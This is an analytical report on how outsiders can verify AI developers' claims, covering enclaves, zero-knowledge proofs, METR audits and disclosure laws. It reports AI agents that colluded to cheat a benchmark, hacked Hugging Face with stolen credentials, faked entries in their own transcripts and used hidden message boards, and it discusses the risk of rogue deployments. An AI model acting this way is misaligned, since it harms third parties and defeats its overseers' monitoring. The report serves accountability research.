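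Fingerprinting a model takes almost no resources, and Tlaie and Farrell recommend checking the fingerprint before a test so that nobody can substitute a simpler or sanitised model. But a fingerprint shows only whether two files are identical. Further training changes it, and so does storing the parameters at lower precision, which developers often do to make a model cheaper to run. An outsider who can't see the file also needs other evidence that the fingerprinted model produced the score.

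### Hardware that signs a record of the test

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a secure enclave or trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter what happens inside. It also takes a fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs it with a secret key the manufacturer built in. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check this signed record, called an attestation.

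A test in an enclave has four steps:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the test program and check the attestation to confirm that the enclave has loaded it.
2. The developer sends the model and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
3. The program runs the test and releases the result.
4. The processor signs a record that ties the result to the fingerprints of the model, the questions and the program.

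Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built such a system on Amazon's cloud and ran three benchmarks, with 500 prompts each, on the small open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B. Their enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs AI models, and too little memory for the full model, so they used a compressed copy. The copy scored 51.4% on the knowledge test MMLU, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Because compression changes the fingerprint, their design can also compress the model inside an enclave and sign a record linking the two versions.

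Schnabl and colleagues report that processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores and $0.12 on a GPU. At those prices, the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processors and about 48 times as much as the GPU. They give the second ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares the ordinary processors with the GPU.

Most of that overhead came from the missing GPU, and newer GPUs have their own protected mode. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work on Nvidia's B200 with protection on and off, and found that protection slowed it by about 1 to 3%. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low figure, but they also report that standard software loses 30 to 40% of its speed until it is properly configured. Either slowdown is small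 for an occasional test, so expense is no longer a good reason for a developer to refuse one.

Developers have begun to try this. OpenMined, which makes software for private data analysis, describes an early pilot in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. It ran a biology test with staff from the UK's AISI and Anthropic, and Anthropic supplied an open-source model as a stand-in for its own. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot with a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluators were AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, and Singapore's AI safety institute. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's parameters, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

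The pilot ran on Google's own cloud, so the company under test also controlled the machines. That matters because known attacks on enclaves often need physical access. In the *TEE.fail* attack, university researchers attached a device to a server's memory to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protections. SecurityWeek reports that the device costs under $1,000 and that the stolen keys also undermine Nvidia's protected mode, which lets an attacker run AI workloads without any protection. Intel (2025) replied that it considers physical attacks of this type out of scope for its products. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on an older AMD processor that uses only software and needs no physical access.

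There is no sign that Google tampered, and a large company would risk a lot by forging an attestation. But an evaluator who suspects the developer should prefer machines that the developer can't touch. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating a test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that a forger would have to break every type, although a flaw in any one type could then leak the model or the questions.

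### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in a chip manufacturer. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model, runs the model, and produces a file that anyone can use to verify that the output came from the fingerprinted model. The file reveals nothing else about the parameters.

Running a model involves billions of small arithmetic steps, and each step is an equation that either holds or doesn't. Checking them all would take as long as running the model, so the checker tests a random combination of them instead. Suppose two equations are wrong, one by +5 and the other by −5. The errors would cancel in a plain sum. But if the checker multiplies the first equation by 812 and the second by 47, the total is off by

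5 × 812 − 5 × 47 = 3,825

The developer can't make its errors cancel, because it doesn't know the multipliers in advance. Real systems use enormous random numbers, so a false calculation has almost no chance of passing. They also add more randomness to hide the parameters.

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes how to extend this from one answer to a score. The parameters stay private, the fingerprint and the test set are public, and the proof shows that the fingerprinted model achieved the stated score on that set. The developer sees the questions because it still has to run the model. An evaluator with a secret test therefore has to use an enclave or retire the questions after one use.

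Until recently these proofs were far too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, which works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. Solberg (2026) published another system in *Sable* the same month.

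| System | Largest model tested | Proving time | Time to check | Size of proof | Hides the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model | 2.4 seconds | 0.2 MB | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters | 59 seconds for one token after a 1,024-token prompt | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 MB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds | 141 MB | No |

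The FlashProve time in the table, from *Maverick* (2026), is for a single request. FlashProve is much faster when it handles requests in bulk. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports about 110 tokens a second on one GPU, or roughly 9 seconds per request, which is 72 to 94 times the GPU time of simply processing the text. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). These figures are Anthropic's own, but it released the code, so outsiders can repeat the measurements.

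At that rate, a developer could prove a model's answers to all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond in about half an hour on one GPU. The evaluator would download 3.7 GB of proofs and need nearly an hour to check them. This works only if each question fits within FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens and the model answers with a single letter. The limit excludes models that reason for thousands of tokens before answering and coding agents that work for hours.

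Sable handles longer texts, up to 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. However, each proof leaks a little information about the model, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the parameters. Sable is therefore suitable for checking whether a service runs the published version of an open-weight model, whose parameters are already public.

#### Proving a stand-in

FlashProve and Sable prove a whole-number version of the model. Commercial services use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding varies with the hardware and with how the service groups requests. A tiny rounding difference can change one word and then everything after it. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the top choice of FlashProve's whole-number model at every position.

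A proven score therefore applies to a close variant of the model that customers use. The difference may be small. Solberg's whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU and within 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But his version of an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, chose the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions in a sample of text. The evaluator should ask the developer to run both versions on the same test and publish both scores.

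Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes to prove the real floating-point computation instead, by checking a random sample of its steps and allowing for normal rounding. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, the chance that k random samples all miss it is

(1 − σ)ᵏ

With σ = 1/2 and 105 samples, that chance is about 1 in 4 × 10³¹. It has to be this small because a dishonest provider could secretly keep making proofs until one passed.

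The system's weakness is that, at the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the words, in every reply and still pass. Lowering this limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 (105 for each of three parts of the check) to 2,073, and proofs then take about 6.6 times as much computation. Song argues that the usual ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, affect far more than half of the computation. That is probably right, but it is less reassuring if someone wants to alter a few important words. The system is also at an early stage. Its main demonstration took 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

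### Working on site or through a neutral host

An evaluator can avoid most of these techniques by working at the developer's offices, as METR has done. The model's parameters stay there, and the evaluator can watch the test being run. Tlaie and Farrell consider this the most secure arrangement, but expect governments to resist foreign inspectors, since AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the evaluator's team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

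Visits take staff time on both sides, and they convince only the people in the room, so everyone else has to trust the evaluator. The evaluator also has to trust that the machine is running the model the developer names. Evaluators can reduce this risk by bringing a program that fingerprints the loaded parameters and publishing the fingerprint with the score. The test questions are also at risk, because the developer's system may log whatever the evaluator enters.

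A neutral host, such as a government laboratory, lets the developer and the auditor keep their secrets from each other, but both have to trust the host's staff and security. A developer may reasonably fear that a small institute would be easier to steal from than its own data centre. An enclave on the host's machines reduces that risk. Tinfoil (2026), a company that offers such services, calls this arrangement a "verifiable clean room", in which the auditor brings the test and the developer brings the model.

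For a secret test of an important model, an enclave on a neutral host's machines looks like the best available choice. The developer can't reach the hardware to forge an attestation, and the host can't read the model unless it breaks the enclave. If the questions are already public and the answers are short, a zero-knowledge proof is better, because nobody has to trust a host or a manufacturer.

### What a proven score leaves open

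A proof or attestation shows that a particular computation took place, but not that the test was any good. A perfect proof of an early FrontierMath score, for example, would have certified the number that the benchmark's faulty answer key produced. Secrecy can even make a bad test harder to notice. The system that Schnabl and colleagues built releases only one overall result from the enclave, so nobody can check the transcripts for signs of cheating the way METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator should ask for a design that returns the transcripts to whoever owns the questions.

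A proof also doesn't show that customers get the model that was tested. OpenAI could have proved o3's first FrontierMath score and still released a smaller o3. Publishing the tested model's fingerprint would have helped only if the public service also had to show which model it was running. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes one way to do this, in which an open-source server in an enclave fingerprints the parameters it loads and includes the fingerprint in its attestation, so that a customer can compare it with the audited model's. Without such a check, outsiders have to rely on statistical tests to detect swapped models.

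A model with the same parameters can behave differently if it has another system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model), a weaker safety filter or less time to reason, so the fingerprint has to cover these as well. Microsoft already does part of this in a service described in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), where a public policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt.

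Proofs also don't reveal unfavourable runs. Meta could have attached a valid proof to the LMArena score of its best Llama 4 variant without mentioning the others it had tested. An evaluator who holds the only copy of a secret test can at least count the runs, because each one needs the evaluator's questions. But a developer can run a public test as often as it likes and prove only the best result.

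*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes that a verifier fingerprint and timestamp all traffic entering or leaving a data centre, so that it could later ask the developer to account for it. This would make it harder to hide a run, although a developer could still use a data centre the verifier didn't know about.

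## Relying on a third-party audit

A cryptographic proof can show what a computer ran, but many important questions concern a company's records, its staff and past events. To learn why a developer's agents attacked another company, or how fast the developer's research is moving, an outsider usually has to trust somebody the developer has given access. The most thorough form of such access is a third-party audit, in which an outside body uses non-public information to check a developer's claims against evidence and standards.

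People also use the word "audit" for much weaker work. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. It called its early work on those models informal pilots or research collaborations. It lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. Nobody formally expected its results to influence a release.

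Before borrowing an auditor's conclusion, an evaluator should find out:

- what the auditor could see
- who chose the questions
- who paid
- who could stop or edit the publication
- whether readers would hear about it if the company withdrew

Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the contracts for these audits, so readers normally have to find the answers in the auditor's report. If the report omits them, the auditor's approval deserves only slightly more weight than the developer's word.

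### Levels of assurance and levels of access

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed "frontier AI auditing" for the most capable models. Auditors would check developers' claims about four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also compare each company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole company, because a model can do harm without being released and because testing one component can give a false picture of the rest.

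The proposal includes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Audits a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best existing practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
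| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, and can rule out any deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

Even the best outside assessments at that time therefore reached only the lowest level, at which an auditor could miss a determined attempt to deceive it. Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that would do the auditing, including AVERI, METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing. That is a reason for some caution about the benefits they predict, but the scale is still useful.

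Charnock and colleagues published their scale of access levels in the same month. It starts from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The code allows this to mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but doesn't describe any of them in practical terms. Charnock and colleagues suggest a concrete meaning for each.

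| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Phrase in the EU code | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries and outputs | Minimal | "best practice" | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Some internals, such as word probabilities | Substantial | "the state of the art" | A large jump in ability |
| AL3 | Everything, including the ability to retrain it | Comprehensive | "more innovative" | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

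This matching is the researchers' own reading of the code, and they expect it to change. Under that reading, a developer can provide "best practice" access by letting a tester send queries and sharing very little other information. An evaluator who learns only that testers had appropriate access should therefore ask which level they had.

The main argument for deeper access is that testers who can only send queries may miss a dangerous ability. Access to a model's internal activations lets them attack it more effectively, and access to its word probabilities gives them steadier results from the same number of questions. More time also helps the developer, because testers who can repeat a surprising result are less likely to raise a false alarm. Apollo Research had only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could do little of that.

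The two scales measure different things. An auditor could provide little assurance despite full access to a model if the company chose every question, and could learn a great deal from the model's logs without access to the model itself.

### Three exercises by METR

METR carried out three large exercises in 2026 on different terms.

| | Frontier Risk Report (May) | Hugging Face inquiry (August) | Acceleration at Anthropic (November) |
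|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Time | One-month assessment window | Six days on site | Eleven weeks |
| Access to models | Best internal models, with raw chains of thought | None to the main model | Mainly data about the models |
| Other evidence | Non-public information on abilities, monitoring and the pace of progress | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' message board and talks with nine researchers | Benchmark scores, training records, surveys and about 15 interviews |
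| Scope | METR designed the process | Seven agreed questions, with dates set by OpenAI | A wide scope agreed in advance, without the most sensitive topics |
| Company's power over the text | Could remove its own non-public information but not veto the report | Could remove any non-public information | Could remove any non-public information |
| Silent withdrawal | Possible until the company approved the use of its information | Not stated | Not stated |

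None of the three fits neatly on Charnock and colleagues' scale, because the level of access to the model did not match the level of information about it. In the Hugging Face inquiry, for example, METR had extensive logs of what a model did but could not ask the model anything. An evaluator should record access and information separately.

### What METR could see

In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI's choice of evidence initially limited what the investigators could conclude. OpenAI planned a two-day visit and gave the three investigators about 80 transcripts of agents' work, then about 200 others when they asked for more. OpenAI had chosen all of these by searching for signs of the intrusion.

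To estimate how much of the activity this covered, Wijk and colleagues took 15 of the agents' messages about the attack and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They could trace only three. OpenAI searched in more detail and traced six, then tried about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. OpenAI estimated that the investigators had been reading about 30% of the relevant activity.

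The investigators had earlier offered OpenAI a choice between assembling a broader set of transcripts and letting them publish with a warning about the gaps. OpenAI chose the warning, saying that a complete set would take too long to assemble. After the tracing exercise, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for the message board's address. The investigators learned only from this larger set that some agents had successfully faked entries in their own transcripts, and they found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts.

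OpenAI deserves credit for repeating a test that showed its own evidence to be incomplete. But a report written after the first visit would have missed the faked entries, even though it would have come from the same investigators at the same company. The evaluator should therefore ask how an auditor knew that its evidence was complete, and give more weight to a tracing exercise like this one than to an assurance from the developer.

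OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident and that even its own researchers could not use it. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could not change one condition at a time to see whether the agents still misbehaved. Explanations of the agents' behaviour therefore rest mostly on the reasoning the agents wrote down.

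For the Frontier Risk Report, METR could query the companies' best internal models and run its own tests. But it still depended on the companies for much of its information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

METR had far more time at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, compared with 18 person-days on site for the Hugging Face inquiry. But METR needed the company's help to use that time well. In a passage that Zvi quotes, it describes two Anthropic researchers who met its team frequently, collected data, did analysis and gave feedback. METR believes they know more about measuring the company's acceleration than anyone else there. Working without them would have been foolish, but their choices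 about which data to collect and how to analyse it may also have shaped what METR saw.

### Who chose the questions

An auditor can answer every question correctly and still leave readers with a false impression if the company chose the questions. OpenAI's playbook for third-party evaluations matches the test conditions to the type of claim, so an audit designed for one purpose may be no use for another.

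The Hugging Face inquiry had seven questions. Six resembled ones that METR had already published as a guide to investigating such incidents. Those six covered which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the benchmark the agents were attempting had contributed to their behaviour.

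The answer to OpenAI's question was yes. The benchmark, ExploitGym, asks agents to break into software by using a specific flaw, and its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. An agent with an impossible task has a strong incentive to look for ways to cheat. This finding is real and useful, but it places part of the cause outside OpenAI. The agreed scope left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, a question from METR's guide that could have pointed to a cause inside OpenAI.

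The scope also excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI said it set the end date at 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. The investigators' transcripts support that. But OpenAI had said publicly that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and that they kept breaking into its own systems after 13 July. A reader who knows only the inquiry's findings could easily mistake a long-running problem for one that lasted about a week.

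METR had more control over the Frontier Risk Report. It assessed whether AI agents inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR designed the exercise to examine companies rather than particular models and to repeat at regular intervals, so that a developer cannot control the timing of an assessment by choosing when to release a model.

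### Who paid

Companies normally pay their own financial auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to keep them happy. Brundage and colleagues suggest several protections against this in AI auditing. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, companies would have to use standard terms so that they couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor, and staff who moved between an auditor and a company would have to wait before working on matters involving their former employer. They also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies.

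METR largely avoids the problem of fees. It says on its website that it is funded mostly by donations, takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It has a small contract with the European AI Office, and the UK's AISI is among its supporters. These public bodies may have views about regulation, but they don't profit when a model looks safe.

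The companies do give METR free use of their models, which is valuable. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the data. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then to 400 million. Processing that took a full day at the final limit would have taken ten days at the first. The investigators had only six days on site, so OpenAI could have made the inquiry much shallower by keeping the first limit, without refusing any request for evidence.

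### Who could change or stop the text

The companies in the Frontier Risk Report had no right to approve it. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them and made only minor edits in response. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements that required it to submit certain reports for approval. A month later, however, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text about GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators have to check the terms of each exercise, since an auditor's best terms may not apply to all its work.

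Even in the Frontier Risk Report, each company could remove or anonymise its own non-public information. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that this judgement was subjective and that several interesting supporting details were removed without a note. Readers therefore can't tell what those details were, only that METR did not consider them highly relevant.

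METR also says that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions. It avoided inviting prominent comparisons between companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but METR needed the companies' goodwill while it was deciding which claims were weak.

In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI could remove any non-public information. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited them to 30, so they paraphrased some of the rest. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues stand by their claims and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. A reader can reasonably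 rely on that statement for the facts but should put less weight on how alarming or reassuring the report sounds.

Anthropic cut much more from the November report, which originally ran to about 100 pages. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, reveal that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and explain whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These rights are valuable because they let METR tell readers which conclusions they can't check.

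#### Silent withdrawal

A company taking part in the Frontier Risk Report could withdraw without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. This creates the same problem as leaving drug trials unpublished. Suppose ten companies begin an assessment and four get alarming results. If two of those four withdraw unannounced, readers see alarming results at two of eight companies (25%), when the true share was 40%.

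If the auditor had named all ten companies at the start, readers would know that two had left and could suspect why. A company might also leave because it lacked the staff to take part, so withdrawing wouldn't prove that its results were bad. Auditors should still announce participants in advance, just as drug companies must register trials, so that a company can't hide a bad result simply by leaving.

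Readers can tell from the Frontier Risk Report that four companies stayed, but not whether others refused, left or were never invited. There is no evidence that any company left, and the option to leave may have persuaded some to join an untested process. METR's main finding was unfavourable to the industry, so withdrawals are unlikely to have produced it. If they affected the finding at all, they probably made it less severe.

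At the start of the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI agreed that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in their published account. This made it harder to remove important evidence unnoticed, but Wijk and colleagues don't say what they could have published if OpenAI had ended the inquiry early.

### The case for redaction and staged access

Anthropic's argument that the redacted details could speed up its rivals is about safety as well as commercial interest. If faster progress makes AI more dangerous, as METR fears, publishing the causes of Anthropic's acceleration could add to the danger METR was investigating.

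That argument justifies withholding a method better than it justifies withholding an estimate. ETV Bharat reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of acceleration. Some of those estimates might have revealed which methods worked, but readers can't judge how many would have. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". That may be true, but it doesn't mean METR was free to publish its reasons for them.

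Developers also have good reasons to widen an auditor's access in stages. Outside evaluations take up staff time, so it makes sense to reserve the deepest access for the models that most need it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to deal with evaluators and that both sides follow standard procedures to avoid long negotiations. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI was still investigating the incident when the outsiders arrived, so it could not have given them a complete account on the first day.

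Staged access works well only if the auditor can show what is missing and get it. OpenAI's investigators could do both because they had a sample of messages to trace and an invitation to return. An auditor with a fixed deadline and no way to measure the gaps would have had to publish findings based on incomplete evidence.

The risk of leaks is a weaker reason to keep information from the auditor itself. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Such rules make it safer for a company to share secrets, but they also leave few colleagues able to check the researchers' work.

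Brundage and colleagues propose giving the public a summary or redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. This would address much of Anthropic's concern, since a regulator is not a competitor. Zvi goes further and wants the US Congress to subpoena METR's unredacted report.

### Dependence on the companies

Critics argue that an auditor that needs a company's permission can't be independent, even if it takes no money. One reader commented below METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." If OpenAI or Anthropic stopped cooperating, METR would lose access it can't get elsewhere, while the company would lose some good publicity.

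When Wijk and colleagues posted their Hugging Face report on the forum LessWrong, one reader praised their work but argued that nobody should call it independent, since OpenAI could edit the text and decline to invite them back. That reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access given to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes. Another objected to the small team, the seven questions and using a model involved in the attack to analyse it. A third accepted that the limits were surprising but pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when their evidence proved inadequate.

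The investigators partly agree with the critics. They write that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. METR also says the Frontier Risk Report "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

These admissions justify caution, but the reports are more than company publicity. OpenAI would probably not have chosen to tell the public that about 700 of its agents joined an attack on another company. A dependent auditor is more likely to omit or soften a criticism than to invent one. Its adverse findings therefore deserve nearly as much weight as those of a fully independent auditor, but its silence about a problem deserves much less.

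Companies should have a chance to comment on an audit, because auditors make factual errors too. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct facts without undue influence over the conclusions. An auditor could make any influence visible by publishing a list of the changes the company requested, marked to show which were accepted. If some of the changes were secret, the auditor could at least publish how many concerned facts and how many concerned tone.

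### What each exercise adds to the developer's word

The Frontier Risk Report concluded that in February and March 2026, AI agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. Without the report, readers would have had to piece this together from the companies' separate accounts, each written by an interested party using its own definitions. METR applied one definition to all four companies and based its judgement partly on its own tests of models that the public couldn't use.

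METR also concluded that the agents could not have made such a deployment highly robust against security measures and monitoring. This conclusion deserves less weight because it depends more on what the companies disclosed about their defences. It is also poor evidence about models built since then, because METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit state the conditions under which its findings hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. A buyer also can't use the report to choose between the four companies.

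The Hugging Face inquiry provides the firmest facts of the three. The investigators had nearly complete records, which showed that hundreds of agents had organised large joint projects to cheat on the test and that one of these projects led to the attack. Without the inquiry, OpenAI could have described the incident as the work of a few faulty agents, and outsiders would have struggled to refute it.

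Their finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is less well supported. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search for deception, but Sol sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The searches could also have missed a few much worse cases.

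OpenAI published its own account of the incident on the same day. The investigators had not seen it beforehand, and checking it was outside their scope. Their report is therefore not an endorsement of OpenAI's claims about its safeguards or planned fixes.

The November report gives readers good reason to believe that Anthropic's progress has sped up, and to doubt the company's earlier description of how much. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. That is below two, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

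The size of the acceleration is much less certain. METR's central estimate is that the models' abilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate based on benchmark scores ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods. That estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The team also disagreed on some points, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

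Anthropic's willingness to let METR publish the figure is weak evidence that the figure is accurate, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had less to lose from news of rapid progress.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It had seen the company's compute records, so this claim deserves considerable weight even though readers can't check it. METR also guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but it calls that figure substantially uncertain. An evaluator who needs a claim to rely on should use METR's more cautious one, that AI is probably responsible for more than half.

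## Using disclosure rules and penalties for false statements

METR has needed a company's consent for all its work with private data, but a state attorney general can demand records. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 after the Hugging Face attack, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the lawsuit's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

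If both figures count the same kind of event, the public knew of about a third of these events. But the figures may count different things, and the lawsuit also comes from an interested party. In the parts of its reply included in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI objects that Bonta is singling it out for a problem every major lab has found, but doesn't address the count. An admission to officials who can punish the company is a statement against interest, so the figure of 80 deserves considerable weight.

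California Attorney General Bonta has not obtained everything he wants through the subpoena to OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it is engaging constructively with his office.

### What a legal duty adds

A company chooses what to cover in a blog post and how to word it, and usually faces little penalty if the post is wrong. A disclosure law can require the company to report particular facts and punish it for lying about them, but can't prevent honest mistakes.

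Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a developer would announce "our safeguards hold" 90% of the time if that were true and 45% of the time if it were false. Suppose also that it would be lying in 10 of those 45 percentage points and mistaken in the other 35. A law that prevented every lie would raise an evaluator's belief after the announcement from 67% to only

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.35) = 72%

if the evaluator started at 50%. A law that made the developer test its safeguards properly could do more, because it would also prevent some of the mistakes.

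A legal duty adds almost nothing if the required statement is too vague to be false, or if nobody is likely to check it. Otherwise, a fine deters a calculating company from lying if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the lie

The table applies this to a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion and an invented 10% chance of detection. It covers the EU's AI Act, two state laws on the most powerful AI models (California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act), and the older Unfair Competition Law that Bonta is using against OpenAI.

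| Law | Maximum fine | Gain above which a lie pays |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $100,000 |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $100,000 |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | $300,000 |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover, here $600 million | $60 million |
| Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation, or $500 million for 200,000 violations | $50 million |

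A company that gained $2 million from a lie would still profit after paying a $1 million fine, even if it were certain to be caught. SB 53's fines apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, and a company at that threshold takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. However, an official finding that a company lied could also lose it customers and encourage other lawsuits.

### California's SB 53

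SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers above the $500 million revenue threshold have the heaviest duties. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to publish and follow a framework on ten subjects, including their risk thresholds, their use of outside assessors and the dangers of using models internally.

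With each new model, these large developers must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can meet this requirement by including the information in a system card. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so, and the law does not require developers to disclose the harness, the number of attempts or most of the other test conditions an evaluator needs to know.

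The ban on materially false or misleading statements covers statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. For large developers, it also covers statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Reporting a false result from a bioweapons test could break this rule, but reporting a false score on an ordinary coding benchmark probably would not. The law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. That is fair to honest companies, but it means that proving a statement false is not enough to win a case. For example, Anthropic's first answer to METR about pressure on the chain of thought might well have qualified for the exception if it had appeared in a public report.

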